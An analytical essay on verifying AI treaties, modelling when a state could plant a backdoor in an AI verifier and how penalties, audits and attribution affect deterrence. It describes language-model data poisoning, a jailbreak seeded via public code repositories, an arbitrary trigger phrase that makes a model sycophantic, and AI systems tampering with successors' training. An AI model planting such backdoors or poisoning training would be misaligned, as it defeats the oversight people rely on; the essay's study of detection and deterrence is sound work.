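Sometimes it remains unclear whether a breach was deliberate. Baliga and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of their paper, describe a worm that reached American war plans in 2008. The leading theory was that a foreign intelligence agency, probably Russia's, had sent it in on a USB drive. Others thought it so unsophisticated that it might have arrived by accident. The Defense Department banned USB drives for years without establishing which explanation was right.

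A is the obvious suspect for a backdoor in its own verifier, but it could plausibly point to others. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider foreign states, disloyal employees, terrorists, and AI systems that tamper with the training of their successors. If the builder trains on public data, an outsider can plant a backdoor without access to the builder's computers. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a lone researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who left text in public code repositories that later let users bypass the safety limits of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

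The presence of other suspects weakens the deterrent, even if they never touch the verifier. Suppose that B will punish A, the verifier's builder, only if it is at least 60% sure of A's guilt. B finds a backdoor and estimates that, of every ten like it, the builder planted seven and outside hackers planted three. B is therefore 70% sure and punishes A. If the hackers become twice as active, they plant six such backdoors for every seven the builder plants. B's confidence falls to 54%, and it does not punish A. A can foresee this, so it has more reason to plant a backdoor.

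Baliga and colleagues show in general that when one suspect grows more aggressive, the others come under less suspicion and so grow more aggressive too. This effect is limited because a builder that cheats more often also attracts more suspicion, and their model always settles at a single equilibrium. But a third country's actions can still raise the risk that A will cheat, even if nothing has changed between A and B.

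Better detection can weaken deterrence when there are several suspects. In one of the paper's examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. At first, it misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect those, but they look like Saudi attacks. Iran is no longer sure enough about attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating after them, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes Iran less sure about attacks that look Israeli, and it stops retaliating after those too. Both countries end up attacking at every opportunity, up from 80% of opportunities for Israel and 50% for Saudi Arabia.

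A telltale clue can cause similar trouble. In another example, the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. It can retaliate with confidence when it finds the code in an attack. But when an attack seems to come from North Korea and the code is missing, the United States is less sure than before that North Korea is responsible, and North Korea's rate of attack rises from 25% to 33%. If B learned to recognise the habits of A's engineers, A could benefit in the same way from a backdoor that didn't show those habits.

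An attacker can also imitate someone else. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to Baliga and colleagues, attackers prefer to imitate a state that is already aggressive and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. Everyone knows that A built the verifier, so A would be easy to frame. A third state that wanted to wreck the agreement could poison A's public training data with a crude backdoor and wait for B to find it.

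B might do this itself if the treaty gave it A's deposit or extra training rights after a conviction. A could also post documents containing its own trigger across the internet, so that a later investigation would seem to point to an outsider.

### Telling a planted backdoor from a defect

Intention distinguishes a backdoor from a fault. Thomas (2018), in *Backdoor detection systems for embedded devices*, defines a backdoor as something a system intentionally includes to undermine its expected security. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes a three-part test of intent, consent and access, all of which a mechanism must meet. A laboratory can show that a certain phrase makes the verifier miss violations, but that isn't enough to show that anyone intended it.

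Planted flaws are especially difficult to tell from accidental ones in trained models. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) prove in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the structure of the training data, planted backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur in the data naturally. Their detection method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, so a careful builder could try to evade it by planting a weaker one. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that image models trained in the standard way on clean data contain natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor. In one kind, a small patch added to a picture changes the model's answer.

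One case shows how suspicious an apparent accident can look. The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs, sometimes adding irrelevant details about who would use them. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote insecure code 19% of the time without such details, and 27.2% of the time when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

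CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, even though the evidence includes a trigger, a harmful effect and a possible political motive. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's values may have taught it to associate the trigger words with bad things, and that this association then affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause. If B found a similar pattern in A's verifier, it would have good reason to reject the verifier but little basis for penalizing A heavily.

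An arbitrary trigger with a precise effect would be stronger evidence. Khilar gives the example of a model that answers questions correctly until the words "Quartz ledger" appear at the start, and then agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. These words have nothing to do with the questions, so an accidental association is much harder to believe than in the Tibet case. But B must count its failed attempts. If it tries 24,000 phrases and one in a thousand changes the verdict by accident, it will find 24 "triggers" in an honest verifier. B could guard against this by having a neutral laboratory test its best candidate on new cases, using a sealed copy of the verifier.

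The laboratory could confirm that the trigger works, but not who put it there. To work that out, B needs to know when the trigger entered the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend digitally signed copies of the model from each stage of training, records of where the data came from, and logs that nobody can alter. Suppose the trigger works on the copy saved after fine-tuning but not on the copy saved before. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so an attacker would usually have needed inside access, and B could largely rule out a stranger who had poisoned a public website. If the trigger already worked before fine-tuning, outsiders would remain plausible suspects. An insider might also have been working for another state, so even good records may identify the building where someone planted the backdoor but not the government responsible.

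B could also repeat the training with the suspect documents removed, or with different random numbers. If the flaw returned every time, it would probably be a defect of the training method. If it disappeared when B removed 250 suspect documents, somebody probably wrote them to cause it. Finding nothing odd in the data wouldn't clear A. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoned examples that an AI reviewer failed to filter out even when it knew exactly how the attack worked. They also cite backdoors that a model learns by generalising, even though neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in its training data.

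The most convincing evidence would be A's use of the backdoor. If the same arbitrary string appeared in the settings of a forbidden training run, neither an accident nor an outsider's prank would explain it well. B would still have to show that the logs were genuine, and by then A might already have its forbidden model.

A cheating certificate avoids the question of intent, and an honest A could keep α low by following the agreed training procedure carefully. But the certificate would not catch a backdoor in truthfully declared data, and a rule that punished A for every serious flaw would again punish honest mistakes.

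B can use a lower standard of proof for rejecting the verifier than for punishing A. A one-in-three chance of a backdoor is enough reason to refuse an update, and a mistaken refusal only gives A some extra work. Baliga and colleagues likewise find that a state that can commit in advance may do best to retaliate less after ambiguous evidence and more after clear evidence. But A can exploit the higher standard for punishment by designing a backdoor that looks like a defect. If B would find 10% of such backdoors but could prove A's responsibility for only a fifth of those, *d* is 2%, and the penalty has to be 49 times A's gain to deter A, instead of 9 times, even if B never accuses an honest builder.

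## Whether heavier penalties reduce cheating

If B expects to discover and prove only 2% of backdoors, it could try to compensate with a heavier penalty. Much of the economic theory of law enforcement since Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime supports this. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) explain in *Opening the Black Box* that a fine costs a government little while detection costs a lot, so it can save money by raising the fine and inspecting less.

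But B has less reason to pay for inspections if it thinks the penalty has already deterred A from cheating. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) that this can cancel the effect of the penalty completely.

### The penalty paradox

Suppose that for each update of the verifier, A chooses whether to insert a backdoor and B chooses at the same time whether to inspect. B loses *k* by inspecting and gains *r* by catching a backdoor. A gains *G* from a backdoor and, if B catches it, loses *P* but keeps *G*.

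If B inspects with probability *y*, A gains *G* − *yP* on average from a backdoor, which is zero when *y* = *G*/*P*. If A plants a backdoor with probability *x*, B gains *xr* − *k* on average from an inspection, which is zero when *x* = *k*/*r*. At equilibrium, both players use these rates, so a heavier penalty *P* makes B inspect less often but doesn't change how often A cheats, which depends only on B's cost *k* and reward *r*.

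With *G* = 1, *P* = 10, *k* = 1 and *r* = 5, B inspects 10% of updates and A plants a backdoor in 20% of them. If the penalty doubled to 20 and B kept inspecting 10% of updates, A would lose an average of 1 per backdoor and would stop planting them. B would then gain nothing from inspecting, so it would inspect less. Once its inspection rate fell to 5%, A would be willing to cheat again. Cheating would settle at 20% as before, because at any lower rate B would lose more from an inspection than it gained on average.

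B also misses more backdoors as the penalty rises. Undiscovered backdoors get into 18% of updates with a penalty of 10, 19% with a penalty of 20, and 19.8% with a penalty of 100. If each one does 5 units of damage, the extra damage exactly cancels what B saves on inspections, and B loses an average of 1 unit per update whatever the penalty.

Tsebelis called the mistake behind the usual view the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Crusoe, alone on his island, can treat the weather as a probability because it doesn't react to his plans. A driver can't treat the chance of being caught speeding the same way, because police officers react to what drivers do.

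The paradox is worse when B's test is weak. If an inspection finds a backdoor with probability *f*, the cheating rate becomes *k*/(*fr*), which is 40% when *f* is 50% and 100% when *f* is 20%. Below that, an inspection isn't worth its cost even when B is certain that A has cheated, so B never inspects and A always cheats, however large the penalty. In the earlier game, where B had a fixed number of audits that cost nothing to use, a heavier penalty could make up for a weak audit.

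### Ways out of the paradox

B can avoid this by committing to an announced inspection plan. Suppose the treaty requires B to inspect 6% of updates. With a penalty of 10, A gains an average of 0.4 from a backdoor, so it always cheats. With a penalty of 20, A loses an average of 0.2, so it builds honestly. The heavier penalty deters cheating, as Becker's theory predicts, because B can't respond by inspecting less.

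Kilgour and Brams (1992) show in *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* that such a commitment can deter violations with certainty, but only if the inspector's probability of detection is above a threshold. So B needs a reasonably good test as well as a binding promise.

The paradox also assumes that catching a cheat is worth the same to B whatever the penalty. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, broke the payoffs in Tsebelis's game into their components, rebuilt them using empirical findings, and concluded that severity may affect offending. Severity would affect A's behaviour if it changed *r*. B might receive the penalty, for instance as a forfeited deposit, or suffer from imposing it, as Iklé expected when he wrote of a "double sacrifice". The table starts from *r* = 5 and shows how often A would cheat in each case.

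| Penalty (with *G* = 1) | B inspects | A cheats if punishing costs B nothing | A cheats if B receives the penalty | A cheats if punishing costs B a tenth of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 6.7% | 25% |
| 20 | 5% | 20% | 4% | 33% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 20% | 2.9% | 50% |

If punishing A also harms B, a heavier penalty leads to more cheating, because B has less to gain from catching A. A deposit that A forfeits to B reduces cheating, but it also gives B a motive to accuse A falsely.

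Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) offer another reply to Tsebelis in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. They replace the two calculating players with populations of citizens and inspectors who learn by imitation. In each round, a randomly chosen citizen and inspector play the game and compare their payoffs with those of another pair. Each may then copy a counterpart who did better, and is more likely to do so when the difference in payoffs is larger.

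In very large populations, this produces endless cycles. Crime rises until inspections become worthwhile, inspections drive crime down, and inspectors then stop inspecting until crime rises again. The average crime rate over a cycle is still *k*/*r*, which does not depend on the penalty. In a small population, chance eventually ends the cycle. When only a few criminals remain, they may all happen to reform, leaving no criminals for others to copy.

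Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each setting, usually with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. Very heavy penalties usually eliminated crime, because the cycle then passes close to zero crime. Penalties barely larger than the gain also eliminated it, because the cycle then passes close to the point where every inspector inspects, and crime can't survive once they all do. Crime was most likely to take over when penalties were moderate.

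This is weak support for threatening A with an enormous penalty. Crime dies out in the model because citizens can only copy behaviour they see, whereas A can think of planting a backdoor at any time. The result for heavy penalties also depends on the model dividing every chance of switching by the largest possible difference in payoffs. When the penalty is enormous, criminals who get caught therefore reform quickly while inspectors hardly change their habits. B may also be slow to change, and a government that takes years to cut its audit budget would give a heavier penalty time to work.

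But when inspectors in the model are very rare compared with citizens, the penalty no longer affects the outcome, which depends instead on the initial crime rate. If that rate is below *k*/*r*, inspectors soon stop inspecting and crime takes over. Similarly, several years of clean audits might persuade B to disband its audit team just when A was becoming interested in a backdoor.

### Better tests and fewer inspections

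Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, applies similar reasoning to agreements between states that have no court or police force above them. The article examines when such an agreement is desirable, what is needed to maintain it, and how better verification changes both cheating and inspection. One paradoxical result is that states will use verification technology less often as it improves.

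In the running example, if an inspection finds half of all backdoors, B inspects 20% of updates and A cheats in 40% of them. If B develops a perfect test, those figures fall to 10% and 20%. Each inspection now deters A more, so B needs fewer of them. Each is also more likely to catch a backdoor, so inspecting is worthwhile for B even when A cheats less. A better test therefore reduces cheating as well as inspections, while a heavier penalty would have reduced only inspections. A politician who judged the agreement by the number of inspections would wrongly see the decline as a bad sign.

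The agreement is worth having for B only if it brings benefits, such as keeping A from training dangerous models most of the time, that outweigh what B loses to inspections and undiscovered backdoors. Those losses average 2 per update with the weaker test and 1 with the perfect one. They don't depend on the penalty, so threatening A more severely can't make a bad agreement worthwhile for B unless B also commits to inspecting.

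Without an outside enforcer, the penalty is limited too. If B can only punish A by leaving the agreement, A loses at most what the agreement was worth to it. If the agreement was worth 5 times the gain from a backdoor, *P* can't exceed 5, and *d* must be at least 20% to deter A.

### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) tested whether people behave as the paradox predicts. Its 196 participants played either "inspectees", who could steal money from each other, or inspectors, who could pay to catch them. Heavier punishment led to less inspection, as the theory predicts, but it also led to less theft.

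Rauhut and Junker (2009) give more detail in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, which probably draws on the same 196 people. Participants at a laboratory in Leipzig earned money in a quiz, then played 30 rounds in groups of two inspectees and two inspectors, with new groups each round. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector spent 5 points to check one inspectee and received 10 for catching a theft. The punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest, and some sessions began with the heavier punishment to rule out an order effect.

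In theory, the heavier punishment should have reduced the inspection rate from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. But inspection fell by less than predicted, so stealing wasn't worthwhile when the punishment was heavy. Theft fell too, and the effect on theft was even stronger than the effect on inspection.

Rauhut and Junker simulated players with various weaknesses in reasoning, and concluded that punishment deters crime because people aren't fully rational. If they are right, the laboratory results may be too encouraging for B, because a government can hire people to work out that a heavier penalty would let it inspect less, and it may want to save the money. But Rauhut found that people learn only slowly in this situation, and many governments also learn slowly.

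Friehe and colleagues studied what people infer from a heavy penalty. In their online experiment, 675 people played once in groups of three. The first player could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. The second chose the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%, and a higher chance cost more. The fine was 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points, and the first player knew the fine but not the chance of detection. In some groups the third player set the fine, in others the second player did, and in the rest a computer drew it at random.

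When people chose the fine, enforcers tended to choose more detection if the fine was heavier, the opposite of what the paradox predicts. This pattern didn't appear when a computer set the fine at random. Enforcers may have treated a heavy fine as a sign that the offence mattered. The experiment isn't a direct test of Tsebelis's game, because the enforcers weren't paid for catching anyone.

The potential takers didn't notice this. About a third expected more detection with heavier fines, about a third expected less, and the rest expected no change or showed no clear pattern. On average, the size of the fine made almost no difference to their estimates, but they still took the money less often when the fine was higher. For someone who cared only about money, taking it was worthwhile at the lowest fine until the chance of detection reached 94%, but at the highest fine only until it reached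 44%.

B therefore can't assume that A will read a heavy penalty as a sign of serious audits. A needs separate evidence of how often B inspects and how well its tests work.

People may also lose their fear of inspections that they never see. In *Breaking bad* (Hakimov and Kajackaite, 2022), participants in a large online experiment repeatedly had a chance to lie for money. Few cheated when the experimenters promised not to check, or when participants knew there would be checks. But when people didn't know whether anyone was checking, those who went several rounds without a check began to cheat much more, and eventually cheated more than anyone else in the experiment.

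Rare audits could have the same effect on A. If B audits 1% of monthly updates, there is a 55% chance that five years will pass without an audit. If it audits 10%, the chance is about 0.2%. With perfect tests, a penalty of 100 times the gain at the lower rate should deter A as well as a penalty of 10 times the gain at the higher rate. But A's officials are much more likely to have seen inspectors at work at the higher rate. Choosing the updates to audit by public draw might help remind them that the risk is real.

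Adding another player can change the effect of a penalty again. Spengler (2014), in *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption*, analyses a game between a client who may offer a bribe, an official who may accept it and return the favour, and an inspector. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty for the client makes corruption more likely. When Spengler tested a simple version of the game in a pilot experiment, average behaviour partly followed the direction of the predictions but not their size, and individual players didn't follow them. This is too little evidence to act on, but if A could bribe a member of the audit team, B should consider that punishing A more heavily might not be the best way to prevent it.

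B could also reward A for honesty, for example by offering access to B's chips after a series of clean audits. In a laboratory inspection game with employers and workers, rewards were more effective than sanctions when employers could use either at their discretion.

### Certainty and severity

Outside the laboratory, researchers have argued that the certainty of being caught is often a more reliable deterrent than the severity of the punishment. Friehe and colleagues cite a prominent body of this research, which the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed in 2013. Evidence on severity alone is mixed. Rauhut and Junker list field studies that find that punishment reduces crime and others that don't, along with a review that recommends "accepting the null hypothesis", meaning that harsher sentences make no difference.

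Doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of punishment when only the average loss matters. But the people who decide whether to plant a backdoor may not feel a very heavy penalty in full, since a leader can lose office only once. If A's leader can lose at most 50, a 1% risk of a penalty of 100 is an average loss of only 0.5 to that leader, and a backdoor worth 1 is still attractive. The leader might also expect to retire before B discovers anything.

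So if B can double either *d* or *P*, it should probably double *d*. Research on crime gives this advice some support, though it concerns people such as burglars and drunk drivers, who may act on impulse or know little about the penalties. A state that plants a backdoor in a treaty verifier would plan the operation for months and know the treaty's penalties, so it might respond more to a heavy penalty than a burglar does. It would also study B's methods more carefully, which makes a high *d* harder to achieve.

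The experiments are even further from the decision A faces. Participants in the study by Friehe and colleagues earned about €15 on average, and a computer imposed every fine. A's leaders would be risking an international crisis, and B's leaders might decide not to punish them. Rauhut and Junker's participants could learn from 30 rounds against changing opponents, while A may make this decision only a few times, always against the same rival.

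The experiments also tested much lighter penalties than B might need. The heaviest fine was 5 times the gain from cheating in Rauhut and Junker's experiment. It was less than 1.3 times the gain in Friehe and colleagues' experiment, where the chance of detection was never below 25%. These results make it plausible that a heavier penalty reduces cheating when detection is fairly likely and punishment is certain. They provide almost no evidence about a penalty of 99 times the gain with a 1% chance of detection, the combination B would have to rely on if its tests were poor.

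## When the verifier is worth accepting

A modest chance of discovery may deter A from planting a backdoor worth little, but not one that would decide the rivalry between the two states. Since B bears the loss if deterrence fails, it also needs a rule for when to accept A's verifier.

### B's side of the bargain

Let *q* be B's estimate of the chance that A has planted a backdoor. Let *V* be the value to B of a working verifier, and *L* its loss from a backdoor that it never discovers, both compared with having no verifier. We assume that discovering a backdoor leaves B where it would be with no verifier. B should then accept when

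(1 − *q*)*V* ≥ *q*(1 − *d*)*L*.

With *V* = 1, *L* = 20 and *d* = 10%, this becomes 1 − *q* ≥ 18*q*, so B should accept only if *q* is below about 5%.

*L* can be much larger than *V* because a compromised verifier may be worse than none. B holds back while A goes ahead, whereas without a verifier B would stay suspicious and might train models of its own. The table shows the highest *q* that B should accept when *V* is 1.

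| Discovery probability (*d*) | *L* = 2 | *L* = 20 | *L* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4.8% | 0.50% |
| 10% | 36% | 5.3% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 90% | 83% | 33% | 4.8% |

Raising *d* from zero to 10% hardly changes what B can accept. It helps B mainly because it may change A's behaviour, and therefore *q*.

By the builder's condition, honesty is A's best choice as long as *G* is no more than *dP*/(1 − *d*). With *d* = 10% and *P* = 9, that limit is 1, so *q* is the chance that A values a backdoor at more than 1. Suppose B thinks there is a 70% chance that A values it at 0.5, a 25% chance at 2, and a 5% chance at 20. Then *q* is 30%, and B should refuse. If B raises *d* to 20%, the limit rises to 2.25 and *q* falls to 5%. B can now accept a *q* of up to 5.9%, so it should take the verifier. *d* would have to be 69% to deter A if it values a backdoor at 20.

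B's standard is stricter when it has a good alternative to A's verifier. If B could have a jointly built verifier worth 0.8, a clean verifier from A would add only 0.2, and the highest acceptable *q* would fall from 5.3% to about 1%.

Officials who agree about the tests may still disagree about *L*. With *d* at 10%, an official who puts *L* at 5 would accept a *q* of 18%, while one who puts it at 200 would refuse anything above 0.55%. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar disagreement in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

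### A partner whose aims are unclear

B's estimate of *q* depends on what A wants, which B can't observe. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, analyses this uncertainty for a treaty that limits the size of nuclear tests. The other state may be a violator, which cheats whatever the inspector does, a complier, which never cheats, or a deterrable state, which would like to cheat but won't if the verification is good enough. The inspector must choose how large a seismic reading must be before it accuses the other state. A lower threshold catches more violations but causes more false alarms.

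Against a deterrable state, the best threshold is the most lenient one that still deters, because it causes the fewest false alarms. But if the threshold is even slightly too lenient, the state cheats and the inspector's payoff drops sharply. Weissenberger therefore sees some sense in "excess deterrence", a stricter threshold than the calculation requires.

B faces the same sudden drop. With *G* = 1 and *P* = 9, a *d* of 10% is just enough to deter A. If B has overestimated its tests and *d* is really 9%, A gains an average of 0.10 by planting a backdoor, so it plants one. With *L* = 20, B's average payoff then falls from 1 to −18.2. If B aims for a *d* of 15%, it pays for some extra audits, but it still deters A if the true *d* is a third lower than planned, or if *G* is 1.5 instead of 1.

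Deterrence isn't always worth the false alarms. Suppose the other state is certainly not a violator, the deterrent threshold causes a false alarm 20% of the time, and a false accusation is half as bad for the inspector as a missed violation. Using that threshold is better than accepting every test unseen only if the other state has a more than 10% chance of being deterrable. Weissenberger finds that when that chance is low enough, the inspector should give up on deterrence, treat the other state's behaviour as fixed, and choose a threshold based on the odds. If the other state is very probably a violator, the best policy may be to have no treaty.

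*q* can't be lower than the chance that A would plant a backdoor whatever the penalty. If B puts that chance at 6%, then with *V* = 1, *L* = 20 and *d* = 10%, no penalty can make the verifier acceptable. B would have to improve its tests or find a way to reduce *L*.

### When the gain is decisive

The table keeps the penalty at 99 and raises A's gain from 1 to 1,000.

| A's gain (*G*) | *d* needed if discovery cancels the gain | *d* needed if A keeps the gain |
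|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% | No *d* is enough |
| 1,000 | 91% | No *d* is enough |

Even these figures overstate deterrence when the gains are largest, because the penalty wouldn't stay at 99. Sanctions and other punishments require someone able to impose them. If a forbidden model let A disable B's weapons and computer networks, B might discover the backdoor a day later and be unable to respond. *P* would fall to zero when *G* was greatest. Only the risk of discovery before the attack could deter A.

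It is uncertain whether any lead in AI would be that decisive. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare their large training runs and let a joint body monitor them. This is plausible if both countries expect development to continue and neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. But if a large enough lead brings a lasting, decisive advantage, the leading country has no incentive to accept monitoring.

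This gives B a reason to ask why A signed. If A thinks that leads in AI are temporary, it may sincerely want each side to have warning of what the other is doing. If A expects a decisive lead and signs anyway, it may be planning to evade the monitoring. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for judging whether the first country to develop artificial general intelligence would make temporary or self-reinforcing gains. But A's belief about this matters more for deterrence than the correct answer, because a government that wrongly believes it is one training run away from permanent dominance will be just as hard to deter as one that is right.

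### Discovery in time

Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001), in *Timely inspection and deterrence*, studied inspections that must find a violation within a "critical time" to meet the agreement's aims. The idea comes from nuclear safeguards, where the critical time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into a bomb. In their model, a cheat gains as much from a violation discovered too late as from one that is never discovered.

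Suppose an agreement lasts for *N* periods, each as long as the critical time. The inspector can inspect at the end of *k* of them, and an inspection finds a violation from that period with probability *f*. If the inspector chooses the periods at random, the chance of finding a violation in time is *kf*/*N*. Leaving false alarms aside, honesty pays when

*kf*/*N* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *P*).

This is the builder's condition again, except that only timely discoveries count towards *d*. Avenhaus and Krieger illustrate it with a night watchman at a museum. His shift lasts 12 hours and a theft takes a quarter of an hour, so the shift has 48 periods. If the penalty is three times the gain, the chance of catching a thief in time must be at least a quarter, so the watchman has to make 12 rounds, or one an hour.

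For A and B, the critical time starts when A first uses the backdoor and ends when A has trained the forbidden model and copied it somewhere safe. Suppose B audits the verifier at two random times over two years, and each audit has a 20% chance of finding the backdoor.

| Time A needs to finish the model | Chance of discovery in time | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 9*G* |
| 3 months | 5% | 19*G* |
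| 1 month | 1.7% | 59*G* |

So as training gets faster, the same audits deter less. B can partly make up for this by testing hardest before installation.

B also needs time to respond. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, call this the weak point of the critical-time approach in nuclear safeguards, because a serious international reaction may take weeks or months, longer than making the bomb. If A needs six months and B's government takes four months to agree on a response, B must discover the backdoor within the first two months. The chance of discovery in time then falls from 10% to 3.3%, and the penalty needed rises from 9*G* to 29*G*.

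For this reason, Avenhaus and Krieger prefer to plan inspections so that they find violations as early as possible on average, without a fixed deadline. They compare the two approaches in an example with one inspection and three possible dates. With a deadline, the inspector should choose each date with equal probability, and the penalty must be more than twice the gain. If earlier detection is simply better, the best probabilities are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. When the best and worst outcomes have the same values under both approaches, the inspector is safer planning for the deadline. B should therefore probably plan its audits as though a late discovery were worthless, even if it would still have some use.

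More frequent audits can help, but false alarms limit how often B can audit. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's numerical examples, the penalty equals the gain from cheating, and each inspection of an honest party has a 25% chance of causing a false alarm, which harms that party about a twentieth as much as the penalty would. By their formula, 33 inspections are enough to deter cheating if the agreement covers 50 periods, but no number is enough if it covers 120. Over 120 periods, an honest party would suffer so many false alarms that it would do better to cheat at once and be caught, because the inspections then end. If faster training forces B to audit every few weeks, B will need tests that very rarely accuse an honest builder.

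Daley writes that detecting a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". He recommends checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated consequences. Graduated consequences might also shorten B's response time, because a government needs less evidence and debate to order an extra inspection than to impose a heavy penalty.

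### One large cheat or many small ones

A backdoor is easier to deter if A must use it repeatedly. Suppose A wants to hide twenty small violations, each worth 1, with a 10% chance of exposure each time and a penalty of 9 if exposed. A breaks even on each violation taken alone. But it has only a 12% chance of hiding all twenty, and if exposed it would also lose whatever it expected to gain from the rest of the agreement. If a single violation is worth 20, A takes the 10% risk only once, and its average gain is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 9 = 17.1.

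A long agreement also lets B learn about A. Suppose B starts with a *q* of 10%, and each audit independently has a 10% chance of finding a backdoor if there is one. Each clean audit reduces the odds of a backdoor by a tenth. After seven clean audits, *q* is just over 5%, low enough for B to accept the verifier when *V* = 1 and *L* = 20. This works only if the audits differ enough to be independent.

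Years without a known violation are even weaker evidence. A might leave its backdoor unused through a decade of minor training runs and save it for a decisive one. So B shouldn't rely on the verifier for a decisive run just because it has a good record on minor ones. B would need new evidence that the verifier is clean, or a separate check on the largest runs.

### The least guarded route

A may not need a backdoor. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four main tasks: confirming that each side used its chips as it declared, checking that those uses follow the rules, accounting for all the computing in known data centres, and finding hidden data centres. They argue that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it through the weakest task, because a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected.

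Suppose a forbidden model is worth 1 to A and the penalty is 9. A can hide the training with a backdoor, disguise it as other work in a known data centre, or do it in a secret data centre.

| Route | Chance of discovery | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the verifier | 30% | −2.0 |
| Disguised use of a known data centre | 20% | −1.0 |
| Secret data centre | 5% | 0.5 |

A builds the secret data centre and puts no backdoor in the verifier. Doubling the chance of finding a backdoor would make no difference, but raising the chance of finding a secret data centre to just over 10% would deter A completely. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that cost matters too. If the secret data centre cost A an extra 0.6, that route would no longer be worthwhile either.

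If A can easily cheat in a secret data centre instead, the verifier is safer to accept but less useful. A has less reason to plant a backdoor, so *q* falls, but *V* also falls because even a clean verifier can't report on the secret site. B should therefore estimate *V* from the violations the verifier would actually prevent.

B can also create a single point of failure by giving the verifier too many jobs. If six independent sources each had a 10% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it is 47%. But if A's verifier processes the reports from all six, a single backdoor could suppress all six reports. B should receive at least some of that evidence directly.

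### Two uses for the same verifier

B might accept a verifier for one purpose and refuse it for another. Suppose B could use A's system for routine reporting, to check that both states have filed complete records of their safety tests, or as the only check on a ban whose breach would give A a decisive advantage. The illustrative figures below use a penalty of 99 and a *d* of 10%.

| | Routine reporting tool | Only check on a decisive ban |
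|---|---|---|
| A's gain from an undiscovered backdoor (*G*) | 1 | 1,000 |
| *d* needed to deter A | 1% | 91% |
| Value to B of a working verifier (*V*) | 1 | 10 |
| B's loss from an undiscovered backdoor (*L*) | 2 | 1,000 |
| Highest *q* that B should accept | 36% | 1.1% |

B should accept the reporting tool, because B's tests are far more than enough to deter A, and even a serious misjudgment of A would do limited harm. To accept the verifier for the ban, B would have to be almost 99% sure that A had not compromised it, but B's tests are far too weak to deter a state that expects to gain 1,000. B might still be that confident if A clearly regarded a race to superintelligence as a disaster for itself, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues it should. B would then be relying on its reading of A's beliefs rather than on the penalty.

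B can make the second use more like the first by reducing what a backdoor can achieve. In *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, Lippitz and Strait (1989) point out that inspections can deter by making detection more likely or evasion less valuable. They count deterrence as effective if it prevents evasion that matters militarily. B can likewise tolerate some risk of small violations if a backdoor can't hide a large one.

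Other evidence helps mainly by deterring A. Suppose B's satellites and informants would expose half of A's violations in time, whatever the verifier reported. An undiscovered backdoor would then do half as much damage on average, but a working verifier would also be half as valuable, so the highest acceptable *q* would stay the same. But A's total risk of exposure would rise from 10% to 55%, which should greatly reduce *q*.

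Letting each verifier be used only for a short time limits how long A can benefit from one backdoor. If a forbidden model takes a year to train and the verifier expires after six months, A has to plant a second backdoor in the replacement and get it past B's tests. If B has an independent 10% chance of finding each backdoor, its chance of finding at least one rises to 19%. The replacement must be a new version that B examines, because renewing the old one would add no risk for A.

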